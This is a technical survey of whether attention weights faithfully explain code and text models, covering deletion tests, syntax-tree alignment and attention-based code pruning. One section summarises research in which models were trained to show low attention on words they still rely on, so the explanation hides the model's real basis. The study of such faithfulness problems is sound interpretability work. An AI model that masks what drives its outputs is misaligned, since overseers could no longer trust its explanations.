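Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only the weaker claim that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They did not examine how those vectors relate to the original words. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the last part of the network. This leaves the remaining vectors unchanged and avoids feeding damaged text to the encoder.

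The experiments used document classification problems with five or ten classes. The main model pools words into sentence vectors and then pools those vectors, and the experiments tested the attention weights in the second step. Erasing the highest-weighted sentence changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the collection. Erasing a random sentence changed it even less often, so the weights contain some information about which sentences affect the prediction.

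Redundancy explains part of this, because any one of several sentences in a question about sport may be enough to identify the topic. Serrano and Smith still found the result surprising, since these models typically pool ten or fewer sentences.

They then erased vectors in order of attention weight, highest first, until the predicted class changed. This usually required erasing fewer vectors than a random order did. But in ten of the 16 models with an encoder, ordering by gradient required fewer erasures than ordering by attention for more than half of the documents. They conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

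The gradient's advantage follows from the earlier formula for pooling models. The derivative of a label's score with respect to $\alpha_i$ is exactly $h_i \cdot u$, which measures the agreement between $h_i$ and the label's vector $u$. An attention map leaves this agreement out.

### The reply: weights belong to the trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but reject the argument from alternative weights. A trained network computes its weights from the same vectors that it pools, and it learned both together. The search picks new weights for each text separately, without computing them from the vectors, so it doesn't show that any trained model would produce them.

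"Attention is not not Explanation" also argues that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one possible. An average film review in its data has 179 tokens, and a two-class model reduces them to one number. Many weightings can therefore give the same result, but the trained model still uses a particular one.

They propose four tests. The simplest replaces the learned weights with equal ones and retrains the model. The scores below are F1:

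| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| News articles | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Attention adds almost nothing on the last two datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter drop them. The near-zero correlations for the newsgroup posts about baseball are therefore weak evidence against attention in models that depend on it. code2vec clearly does depend on it, since its F1 falls by nine points when all the weights are equal. Bui and colleagues don't report a comparison with equal weights for AutoFocus.

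In its second test, "Attention is not not Explanation" trains the same model eight times from different random starting points. On SST, the attention weights stay similar. For hospital records without diabetes, they vary a lot between runs, so it is less surprising that a search can find different weights there. This supports the paper's case against Jain and Wallace, but it also means that two models trained the same way can produce different maps of the same text in that class.

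Their third test transfers the weights to a simpler network that sees each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
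| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the recurrent model's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself, so the recurrent model's weights are not arbitrary. However, the test measures whether a word is useful for the task, not whether the original model relied on it. Suppose the quicksort classifier from the introduction depends on the name `pivot` but puts its attention on the partitioning loop. Its weights could help another network recognise quicksort even though they are unfaithful to the classifier.

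In their fourth test, they trained the adversarial model, a complete model meant to make nearly the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. This meets their own objection, because a trained network computes the alternative weights. They found such models, but the adversarial weights differed less from the originals than those from the earlier search did, and they usually helped the simple network less than the original weights did. Anaemia is an exception, where the simple network scored 0.932 with the adversarial weights and 0.931 with the originals.

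### Training a model to hide what it uses

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained text models with a penalty for attending to chosen words. The models learned to put little attention on those words while still using them for predictions.

When an encoder mixes token vectors, a high attention weight on one token can reflect information from another. For example, a code model could copy the information in `pivot` into the vector of the neighbouring `=`, then give `=` a high weight and `pivot` almost none. The prediction would still depend on the name `pivot`, and renaming the variable would change the label.

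Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so this doesn't show that models usually hide what they use. But it does show that an attention map can't prove a model ignores something. For example, if a company trains a model to look as if it ignores an author's name in a file header, the name could appear pale on the map even if the model relies on it.

### Why deletion is no neutral judge

Many of these arguments judge attention by whether it matches the effect of deleting a token, but deletion is itself a flawed test, partly because tokens can be redundant.

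Suppose a classifier recognises quicksort by either of two names, `pivot` and `partition`. It gives "quicksort" a probability of 0.95 if the program contains at least one of them, and 0.10 otherwise. Between these extremes, let the probability be $0.10 + 0.85 \times \min(1, p + q)$, where $p$ and $q$ run from 0 (name absent) to 1 (name present). For a program with both names, the methods give these scores:

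| Method | `pivot` | `partition` |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Token masking | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-value sampling, many orders | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.425 | 0.425 |

Masking either name alone has no effect, as with the two interchangeable statements in the AutoFocus section. The gradient is zero because the probability has levelled off. In Shapley-value sampling, whichever name is restored first raises the probability by 0.85 and the second adds nothing, so each gets half of the 0.85 on average. An attention map that shades both names dark would be right here, but a comparison with single deletions would count it as wrong.

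*AtMan* has this problem too. It leaves the text intact but reduces the attention that one token receives in every head and layer, then measures how much less likely the output becomes. To explain why a model continues "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with "fries", it suppresses each word in turn. The model's loss on "fries", which is higher when the word is less likely, rises from 1.72 to 14.2 when "burgers" is suppressed. The paper notes that suppressing one token at a time often fails when the input repeats information. It therefore suppresses tokens with similar vectors together, which should work for two occurrences of `pivot` but might not work for `pivot` and `partition`.

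The other problem is unfamiliar input, as in the AutoFocus test. This problem is worse for Shapley-value sampling than for single deletions, because the sampling also runs the network on programs with most of their tokens missing.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this problem into their definition of faithfulness. They require two things of an attribution method:

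- Agreement: the scores predict how the output changes after an intervention, within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training prepared it for that kind of intervention, for example by including inputs with masked tokens.

Under this definition, a score is faithful only for a particular model, set of interventions and tolerance. AutoFocus fails the second condition because its network was trained only on complete files. Also training it on files with random statements removed would help.

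Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which trains its Steerling-8B model on masked text, so the definition suits their product. It is still useful. When a deletion test and an attention map disagree, the map may be wrong or the model may be reacting to an unfamiliar input, and only the validity condition helps to tell which.

One score per token isn't sufficient, even when the scores come from a valid intervention. Suppose one predicts the effect of removing several tokens by adding their scores. In the quicksort example, removing either name alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.85. If each name scores $s$, the prediction is off by $s$ for removing one name and by $0.85 - 2s$ for removing both. The worst error is smallest when $s$ is about 0.28, and every prediction is then off by about 0.28. Scores of 0 are exactly right for the single deletions and scores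 of 0.425 for the double deletion, but no pair of scores is right for all three deletions. This limit applies to every map that gives each token one number, whatever method produced it.

### Models that generate text

Unlike a classifier, which has one output to explain, a language model writes many tokens, and each becomes input for the next. The same scores can therefore be used to answer different questions. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), also from Guide Labs, applied integrated gradients to a model's answers to 120 questions. The tokens the model had generated received 29% of the total score, and the question received 25%.

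The task description may matter even when a generated token seems to depend mostly on earlier generated tokens, because the description also influenced those tokens. If a code model has written `for (int i = 0;` and continues with `i`, the earlier `i` helps explain the new one. To find out which words of the task description led to the loop, one has to keep the generated code fixed and score only the description. The same distinction applies to attention weights, because the last row of an attention map includes both the description and the generated code.

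Attention can also look the same when behaviour differs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a language model told not to use a certain word, which it sometimes uses anyway. In the cases where the word was most likely without the instruction, average attention to the word inside the instruction was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when the model avoided it. Average attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both. These averages over heads and layers could hide a few heads that differ, but a reader couldn't tell from a map built from them whether the model was about to follow the instruction.

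#### Moving attention directly

Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too. They started from the idea that function words, which they define as articles, prepositions and punctuation, help language models carry information across a sentence. If function words do this by receiving attention, giving them more attention should improve the models' use of earlier text.

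They added a constant of up to 2 to each function word's relevance value before the softmax, in every head and layer. In the two models for which they report the figures, the largest constant raised average attention to these words by 16% and 24%. The results were as follows:

| Model | Effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points |
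| OPT-1.3B | Better by 1.6 points on average at distances of 10–30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40–90 |

Function words do matter, at least in OPT-1.3B. Replacing prepositions lowered the probability of a later word by 0.06 to 0.10, and at most distances this was a larger drop than replacing the same number of content words caused. Dangal and Shakya conclude that what function words' vectors contain matters more than how much attention the words receive.

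The experiment supports this only in part. Adding 2 to a token's attention score multiplies its exponential by 7.4 before the weights are rescaled, so a rise of at most 24% is modest. The shift was also confirmed only between tokens five positions apart, although many of the null results are for much greater distances. The result for LLaMA-3.2-3B comes from two runs. The experiment boosted a whole class of tokens everywhere, so it provides little evidence about one high weight in one head.

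They also argue that a faster decline in attention with distance doesn't predict worse retrieval. In their strongest comparison, however, the model whose attention declined more did worse, as one would expect if attention mattered. Over 80 tokens, attention falls by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and by 82% in OPT-1.3B. When both models had to pick out a name from that far back, LLaMA ranked it above three distracting names in 58.5% of trials and OPT in 84.0%.

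#### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in an existing test that removes tokens at random, with probabilities based on their scores. A method that gives tokens high scores overall keeps more of the text, which can make it look more faithful. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and last-layer attention kept 17. Random scores did better on the test than attention, 0.132 to 0.052.

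Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a common power, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$. With $\pi = 0.4$, every method keeps 40% of the tokens on average. They measure how much the model's output probabilities change for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95. One version keeps high-scoring tokens and the other removes them, and higher values of the measure are better in both.

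They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. Averaged over both models, the results are:

| Source of the scores | Keeping high-scoring tokens | Removing high-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Gradient | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Input times gradient | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Grad-ELLM, their own method | 0.47 | 0.72 |

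Attention does about as well as the gradient methods and clearly better than chance when the test keeps high-scoring tokens, but no better than random numbers when the test removes them.

However, attention's poor result in the second column and the gradient methods' lead both come mostly from one dataset, BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. BoolQ produced values above 1.5 for one of the models, while most other values were below 0.8. Without BoolQ, attention averages 0.54, the same as Grad-ELLM, compared with 0.52 for input times gradient and 0.51 for random numbers.

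Huang and Chan remove a token by setting its vector to zero, and acknowledge that the result may still differ from natural text. On the dataset whose curves they discuss in detail, the methods mostly beat random scores only when the test keeps or removes more than half of the text. None of the methods, including gradients, is reliable enough to serve as a standard for the others.

### How AutoFocus and the text results can both hold

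AutoFocus's average correlation of 0.65 looks much better than the values of 0.06 to 0.46 for deletion in the table from Jain and Wallace. Much of the gap comes from the choice of statistic. Bui and colleagues report Pearson correlations, which tend to be higher than Kendall's τ for the same data. If both lists followed a joint normal distribution, the conversion would be

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi} \arcsin(r)$$

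and a Pearson correlation of 0.65 would correspond to a τ of 0.45. Attention scores rarely have that distribution, so this is only a rough guide, but it puts AutoFocus near the top of the range for recurrent text models. The two results are less far apart than they look.

The unit of deletion also favours AutoFocus. Adding up scores within a statement can hide mistakes about individual tokens, as in this invented program with two statements:

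| Token | Statement | Attention weight | Confidence drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | A | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 3 | B | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | B | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Attention ranks the two tokens within each statement in the wrong order, and τ is 0.33 for the four tokens. If deleting a statement has the combined effect of deleting its tokens, statement B has the higher score and the larger drop, so attention ranks the statements correctly. Differences in statement length can raise the correlation further, as explained earlier. A high correlation for statements therefore doesn't justify colouring single tokens.

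A recurrent encoder can carry information across a whole text, but a graph network passes it only between neighbours in each round. If the AutoFocus network used few rounds, each node's vector would contain little information from distant nodes. The network would then be more like the averaging encoder, for which attention agreed well with other measures. Recurrent and graph networks both pool vectors just before the prediction, so a pooling layer can't explain the difference between them.

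Whether a high attention weight shows reliance may also depend on the task. A film review can express the same opinion in many sentences, while a sorting program may contain its characteristic comparison or swap only once. That would make programs more like the diabetes records, where the evidence was in a few words and changing the weights changed the output. This is a guess, because nobody has measured how redundant the AutoFocus programs are for its network.

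AutoFocus tested only whether attention scores correlate with the effect of deleting statements. It did not look for other attention weights that give the same prediction, which could exist even if the correlation were perfect. For a network like this one, it is still reasonable to use the scores to choose which statements to inspect first.

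## Which kinds of code tokens receive attention

A single attention map may be dark on `if` for reasons that apply only to that program. Several research groups have therefore added up attention weights over thousands of programs to find out which kinds of token usually receive attention and whether high weights follow the language's grammar. Their results depend heavily on how they add up the weights.

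### Identifiers and separators

In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, Sharma, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained BERT from scratch on about 165,000 Java methods without comments to compare it with the BERT trained on English. They sorted the tokens of other methods into types and measured how much attention each type received in each of the 12 layers.

Sharma and colleagues found that identifiers (the names of variables, methods and classes) received the most attention in layers 1 to 11, at 30% to 45%. Separators, such as brackets and semicolons, overtook them in the last layer. Data types received the least, which surprised the researchers because Java programs depend on data types to compile. The special markers that BERT adds to its input received 0 to 10% on average, compared with 0 to 60% in English text, a range the researchers take from Clark and colleagues.

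Saad and Sharma found that CodeBERT's markers received more attention on average than any kind of code token, so the low attention to markers doesn't hold for all code models. The figures for identifiers must be totals for the whole type, because if each identifier received 30% of every row, a method could contain at most three identifiers.

Totals favour frequent types. The bubble sort method from the introduction has 91 tokens, so an equal share is 1.10% per token. With invented weights, the count could look like this:

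| Type | Tokens | Share of total weight | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separators | 35 | 34% | 0.97% |
| Identifiers | 27 | 32% | 1.19% |
| Operators | 15 | 20% | 1.33% |
| Keywords, data types and numbers | 14 | 14% | 1.00% |

Separators receive the most weight in total, but each one receives less than an equal share, and less on average than any other type. Identifiers make up 30% of this method's tokens, so they would receive 30% of the weight if the model spread its attention evenly. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that identifiers and separators may lead because they are frequent, but they don't report how often each type occurs in their data.

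The same problem affects the comparison of identifiers with markers. A marker is a single token, so 5% of the weight in a method of this length would be more than four times an equal share.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether identifiers are useful for clone detection, the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Classifiers for this task usually use the start marker's vector. Replacing it with an attention-weighted sum of the identifiers' vectors raised CodeBERT's F1 from 0.63 to 0.76. Identifier vectors clearly contain useful information, but the gain may come simply from using more of the program, since the experiment compares one vector with a sum of many and includes no similar test of separators or of all tokens.

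A model can also predict a type of token well while giving it little attention. When Sharma and colleagues hid all tokens of one type and had BERT fill the gaps, it put access modifiers such as `public` in the right places with an F1 of 0.99, although modifiers receive very little attention. They point out that this is easy because Java has only a few modifiers.

### Differences between tasks

Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022), in *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, corrected for token frequency. They trained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT to translate Java into C#, document Java and Python methods, and repair Java code. GraphCodeBERT is a variant of CodeBERT that also learns where each variable's value comes from. Each model has a six-layer decoder that writes the output, and the researchers measured the attention weights from every output token to the input tokens.

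For each of seven token types, they divided the total weight by the number of tokens, then rescaled the seven results to add up to 100%. Finally they added the types together in three groups. Naming covers the method's own name, its parameters and its local variables. Structural covers type names, keywords and the names of called methods. The rest is mostly punctuation and constants. CodeBERT's scores, averaged over the six layers, were:

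| Task | Naming | Structural | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Java to C# | 42.4% | 51.4% | 6.3% |
| Documentation, Java | 63.3% | 29.2% | 7.5% |
| Documentation, Python | 68.0% | 23.8% | 8.3% |
| Repair, Java | 56.5% | 38.0% | 5.6% |

The researchers expected this because a translator has to reproduce the code's structure, while a description depends more on names. The method name alone scores 39% for Java documentation and 46% for Python, compared with about 22% for the other two tasks.

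The result depends partly on how tokens are grouped. In translation, 24 of the 51 percentage points counted as structure come from the names of called methods, which could also be counted as names. Naming would then lead structure by 67% to 27%. Translation would still have the lowest naming score of the four rows, so the difference between tasks is more robust than the claim that translation relies mainly on structure. The Python row isn't quite comparable with the others because the Python data contain no type names.

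Adding up the types' scores also gives the method's name as much say as all local variables together, though there are almost eight times as many local variables. The published scores and token counts allow a rough recalculation for Java documentation:

| Way of counting | Naming | Structural | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the types' scores, as published | 63% | 29% | 8% |
| Average per token in each group, rescaled | 44% | 31% | 25% |
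| Total weight | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| For comparison: share of all tokens | 20% | 23% | 57% |

Punctuation and constants receive nearly half of the total attention weight but less than an equal share per token, like the separators in the invented count. Names receive about one and a half times an equal share. This supports the conclusion that CodeBERT gives names more attention when it writes documentation, but the 63% figure greatly overstates the difference.

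#### When the models fail

Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues then looked at easy cases with poor results. They counted a case as easy if it was in the third of the data where the input had most in common with the expected output, and a result as poor if it was in the lowest third by BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the output shares with a reference answer.

In CodeBERT's failed translations, the structural score was 7.9 points lower than in the whole test set. In its failed documentation, the naming score was 3.2 points lower for Java and 1.6 points lower for Python. In repair, no score differed by more than 0.3 points. The paper concludes that results are worse when a model doesn't attend enough to the tokens that matter for its task.

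The direction of cause is unclear. About half of the failed translations have fewer than 20 tokens, although such short methods are rare in the data. Short methods contain a different mix of tokens, which could lower both the structural score and the BLEU score. A comparison with successful translations of the same length would have helped.

Comparing the two models also contradicts the conclusion. For Python documentation, GraphCodeBERT has a higher naming score than CodeBERT (74.6% against 68.0%) but a much lower BLEU score (4.2 against 19.1), so more attention to the supposedly important tokens evidently didn't make it better. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues suggest raising the weights on a chosen token type to see whether models improve, which would be a more direct test.

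### Attention and the syntax tree

Instead of asking which tokens receive attention, one can ask which pairs of tokens a high weight connects. Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, examined CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on 5,000 code snippets, with separate results for Python, Java and PHP. For each head, they calculated the proportion of high weights that connect tokens with the same parent in the syntax tree:

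$$p = \frac{\sum_{c} \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[A_{ij}(c) > \theta]\; f(i,j)}{\sum_{c} \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[A_{ij}(c) > \theta]}$$

Here $A_{ij}(c)$ is the weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in snippet $c$, and $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. Wan and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.3. The function $f(i,j)$ is 1 if the two tokens have the same parent and are not next to each other in the text. If a head has 200 weights above 0.3 and 100 of them connect such pairs, $p$ is 50%.

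The best heads were in the deepest layers. Head 1 in layer 11 of CodeBERT reached 67.25%, and head 9 in layer 12 of GraphCodeBERT reached 59%. Wan and colleagues also measured how much the weight between two positions varies from program to program. In some heads the weights hardly vary, such as one in layer 2 that attends mainly to the next token. In CodeBERT's best head they vary a lot, so they depend on the code and not just on position.

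Another test measured how well the syntax tree can be rebuilt from attention. The method compared the rows of attention weights for neighbouring tokens, split the code where two neighbouring rows differed most, and repeated this within each part. For Python, the resulting trees had an F1 of 45.4 with CodeBERT and 51.3 with GraphCodeBERT. The best simple rule, which always splits off the first token, scored 26.4.

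#### How many relations the heads miss

A high $p$ doesn't show how much of the tree a head covers. If the snippets contain 10,000 pairs with the same parent, the head with 100 correct high weights has found 1% of them. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) made this objection to Wan and colleagues in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, after testing models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 3,000 Python programs. They found that a threshold of 0.3 discards more than 99.5% of weights.

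With a threshold of 0.05, which gave the best balance between precision and recall, the models captured 30% to 40% of the syntactic relations and about half of the data flow between variables. In encoders such as CodeBERT, the proportion fell in the deeper layers, where Wan and colleagues had found the strongest alignment. Both results can be true of the same model if its deep layers have few high attention weights and most of those match the syntax tree.

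Anand and colleagues also object that the heads with the best precision often attend only to the next token, which usually belongs to the same part of the tree. This objection applies to their own measurements, but it is weaker against those of Wan and colleagues, who excluded neighbouring tokens.

Most of the relations that Anand and colleagues find missing are between identifiers and other tokens. In one example, the keyword `if` attends to `is` but not to the variable `ignore` in the same condition. To measure this, they counted the links that must be added or deleted to turn a head's high weights into the syntax tree's relations. The count per token rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2 when they included relations with identifiers. Including a relation raises the count by one if the head lacks it and lowers the count by one if the head has it, so the rise shows that more than half of these relations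 are missing, though not necessarily all.

#### A comparison with fixed distances

Wan and colleagues don't compare their 67% with a simple rule. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding*, did make such a comparison, with about 18,700 Python and 13,700 Java functions. For each kind of relation, such as the one between a variable and the value assigned to it, they picked the head that most often gave its largest weight to the correct token. The competing rule always chooses the token at a fixed distance, using the best distance for that relation. These are the percentages of correct choices, averaged over all relations:

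| Language | Model | Best heads | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | CuBERT, trained on code | 39.2 | 43.6 |
| Java | CuBERT | 39.7 | 52.7 |
| English | BERT-large | 64.6 | 47.1 |

Attention clearly outperforms the rule in English but does worse than it in code. CodeBERT scored 33.1 for Python, below CuBERT and slightly below the 34.5 of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained only on ordinary text.

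The averages don't show how much accuracy varies between syntactic relations. CuBERT's best head for linking `if` to its `else` was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the rule. The rule did better at linking a variable to its assigned value (71.2%, compared with 39.8% for the best head), because the value is often two tokens after the variable, as in `target = 10`. The heads tend to select frequent tokens, such as parentheses, which accounted for 45 of the 50 errors that Shen and colleagues inspected for arguments of Python function calls.

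The test is strict because it accepts only the first token of the correct element. If any token in the element counts, CuBERT scores 64.3 for Python, slightly above the rule's 63.6. Some heads follow parts of the grammar, but high attention weights do not reliably identify syntactic structure.

### Whether the prediction uses the syntax

If a head's weights follow the syntax tree, syntactic information is available at that point in the network, but the prediction may not depend on it. For example, later layers might not use the output of a head that links every `if` to its `else`. The studies of syntax in this section all compare weights with a tree, and none switches off a syntactic head to see whether the output changes.

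The results of Anand and colleagues cast doubt on whether good predictions require attention to align with the syntax tree. CodeRL writes better code than the model it is based on, but its attention captures no more syntactic relations. CodeGen, with 3.7 billion parameters, captures hardly any in its deeper layers. Anand and colleagues suspect that large models rely on shortcuts and memorised code. Large models might also spread syntactic information over many attention weights below 0.05 or pass it through several layers, and comparing single heads with the tree would miss both.

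### Mining attention patterns with a masked autoencoder

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) intervened on attention heads in StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. They treated each head's table of attention weights as an image.

Every input has 256 tokens, so each picture of the attention weights has 256 × 256 pixels, with the half above the diagonal removed because of the causal mask. Katzy and colleagues take the logarithm of the weights so that attention sinks and other large values don't obscure the rest. They then cut the picture into squares of 32 × 32 pixels, hide half of the squares, and train a network called a masked autoencoder to reconstruct them, which it must learn common shapes to do well. They trained it on 72 million pictures. It represents each picture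 as a list of 512 numbers, which can be used to group similar pictures.

The groups include diagonal lines, vertical stripes where many tokens attend to the same earlier token, and nested squares. The shapes depend on the input: when Katzy and colleagues gave StarCoder2 random tokens instead of Java code, few recognisable shapes remained and the squares disappeared. But the pictures don't include the tokens, so a stripe on a variable name looks the same as a stripe on a semicolon.

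#### Predicting errors

Katzy and colleagues next asked whether they could tell from the patterns if StarCoder2 had completed a piece of Java correctly. For each completion, they recorded which group each head's pattern belonged to, giving 720 labels for the smallest model and 1,920 for the largest. They trained a separate classifier for each kind of completion, on data in which half the completions were correct.

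The classifiers were right 55% to 60% of the time for identifiers, text strings and true/false values, and just over 70% for line endings in the largest model, compared with 50% for guessing. The patterns contain some information about errors, but not much for most tasks. Katzy and colleagues don't compare the classifiers with the probability that StarCoder2 assigns to its own completion, which is available without extra training and might predict errors as well or better.

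#### Switching heads off

Finally, they ranked the attention heads by how much their patterns had pushed the classifier towards "correct" or "incorrect", set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero, and had the models redo 1,000 completions that had been correct and 1,000 that had been incorrect. For line endings, the largest model produced up to 271 more correct completions, a gain of 13.6 percentage points. For text strings, the largest gain was 112 completions, in the smallest model.

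Switching off too many heads made the models fail. In the smallest model, this happened after 100 to 400 of its 720 heads were switched off, depending on the task and the ranking. All the originally correct completions became wrong, and none of the wrong ones were corrected. Switching off random heads reduced performance more gradually, so the ranking finds heads that influence the output.

A head's attention pattern doesn't show whether the head helps or harms accuracy. Accuracy rose when Katzy and colleagues switched off a few heads whose patterns were associated with errors, but it also rose when they switched off a few whose patterns were associated with correct completions. They suggest that several groups of heads compete to produce the answer and that removing some of them settles the competition, though they say this needs more research.

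The gain of 13.6 points also depends on starting with equal numbers of wrong and correct completions. Suppose the intervention corrects 321 of the 1,000 wrong completions and spoils 50 of the 1,000 correct ones, for the same net gain of 271. At those rates, in a model that is normally right 90% of the time, the intervention would correct 3.2% of all completions and spoil 4.5%, making the model less accurate.

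Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head contributes, including the content of the value vectors, so the experiment tests the importance of whole heads. Testing whether a particular stripe or square matters would require changing only the attention weights that form it.

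## Testing attention scores by shortening programs and locating faulty lines

Researchers can measure how well attention scores work for shortening programs before a code model processes them and for finding the lines of a function that contain a security hole. Both involve ignoring low-scoring code, so a wrong score leads to lost accuracy or a missed fault.

### Shortening programs with DietCode

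Part of a transformer's computation grows with the square of the input's length, so short programs are much cheaper to process. Zhang and colleagues built DietCode to remove the code that usually receives the least attention from CodeBERT. It works in four steps:

1. Run CodeBERT on more than 100,000 Java functions and average the attention each token receives over all layers, heads and functions.
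2. Sort the statements into 21 categories, such as method signatures and `return` statements, and calculate an average attention weight for each category.
3. For a new program, choose the set of statements that has the highest total value and fits a length budget.
4. Delete the lowest-scoring tokens from the lowest-scoring statements until the program reaches the target length.

The budget in step 3 is the target length plus the length of the longest statement, which leaves tokens for step 4 to delete. In one example, a function that reads a file has 118 tokens and the target is 60. The longest statement has 18 tokens, so step 3 can keep up to 78 and keeps 77. Step 4 then deletes another 17.

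Choosing the statements is a knapsack problem, in which each statement has a value and its tokens take up space. Method signatures have the highest average weight, 0.0041, and `case` statements the lowest, 0.0023. If DietCode used these averages as values, it would fill the budget with short statements. A two-token `break;` with a weight of 0.0025 would have a value of 0.00125 per token, compared with 0.0005 for an eight-token signature. DietCode therefore rescales the averages to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies them by the number of tokens. The signature then has a value of 1 per token, compared with 0.1 for the `break`.

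DietCode looks up all these weights in a fixed list, so a `return` statement has the same average weight in every program, even if it affects CodeBERT's output in only some of them. DietCode therefore tests whether average attention is a good guide to which code a model doesn't need, and provides little evidence about the attention map of any single program.

Zhang and colleagues cut the inputs to about 60% of their original length and compared three ways of choosing tokens. For code search, where the model has to find the function that matches a description, they used mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which counts a correct function in first place as 1, in second place as 1/2, and so on. They scored summaries by BLEU.

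| Model and task | Full length | By attention | At random | Most frequent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Java search | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| CodeBERT, Python search | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| CodeBERT, Java summaries | 18.95 | 17.29 | 15.63 | 16.13 |
| CodeT5, Java summaries | 20.46 | 19.25 | 17.65 | 18.74 |

For Java search with CodeBERT, training on the task took 11.1 hours instead of 20.8, and testing took 1.8 hours instead of 3.2. Attention beats random choice in every row, so the average weights contain useful information, but the lead in Python search is only 0.01. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because Python has fewer brackets and similar tokens, which leaves less code that is obviously safe to remove.

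The paper also reports search results for CodeT5, but two of the Python rows have the same training and testing times as CodeBERT's. This looks like a copying error, so those results are less reliable.

### Random removal and fixed rules

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Is the Best*, object that attention depends on the model and its training data, whereas the importance of a token should depend on the code. Their alternative, SlimCode, removes tokens by category. It keeps method signatures longest, followed by identifiers, and removes symbols such as brackets and operators early. These are the MRR scores for Java search with CodeBERT, which reaches 0.743 on the full input:

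| Removed | At random | DietCode | SlimCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.706 | 0.702 | 0.740 |
| 20% | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.721 |
| 30% | 0.668 | 0.693 | 0.734 |
| 40% | 0.648 | 0.679 | 0.733 |
| 50% | 0.611 | 0.651 | 0.719 |

DietCode's lead over random removal at 40% is 0.03, the same as in the original study. But it does slightly worse than random removal at 10% and 20%, as it does with CodeT5. In summarisation, DietCode beats random removal at every level for both models.

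The comparison with SlimCode is less fair than it appears in the table. SlimCode shortens a function only if it exceeds the length budget, which is 180 tokens at the 10% level. The average function in the training data has 113 tokens, so SlimCode probably leaves most functions unchanged, whereas random removal takes 10% from every function. DietCode also uses a length budget and should have had the same advantage, which makes its poor results at 10% and 20% more surprising.

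Removing tokens can also improve the results. The model reads only the first 200 tokens of a function, so deleting brackets near the beginning makes room for code that would otherwise be cut off. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why SlimCode does better at 30% removal than at 20%. A score after shortening therefore depends partly on how much additional code the model can read.

DietCode may not save time. On Wang and colleagues' server, randomly removing 40% of the tokens shortened CodeBERT's training for code search by three hours. DietCode needed 6 hours and 45 minutes to shorten the training data by the same proportion, not counting the time to collect the attention weights. It could still save time if someone reused the shortened data for several training runs.

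#### Which tokens the models can do without

To find an order for SlimCode, Wang and colleagues removed one category at a time and trained the models on what was left. For Java search with CodeBERT, the results were:

| Removed category | Share of tokens | Fall in MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 51% | 2.8% |
| Control structures | 12% | 3.8% |
| Method calls | 37% | 8.2% |
| Identifiers | 15% | 12.5% |
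| Method signature | 16% | 12.7% |

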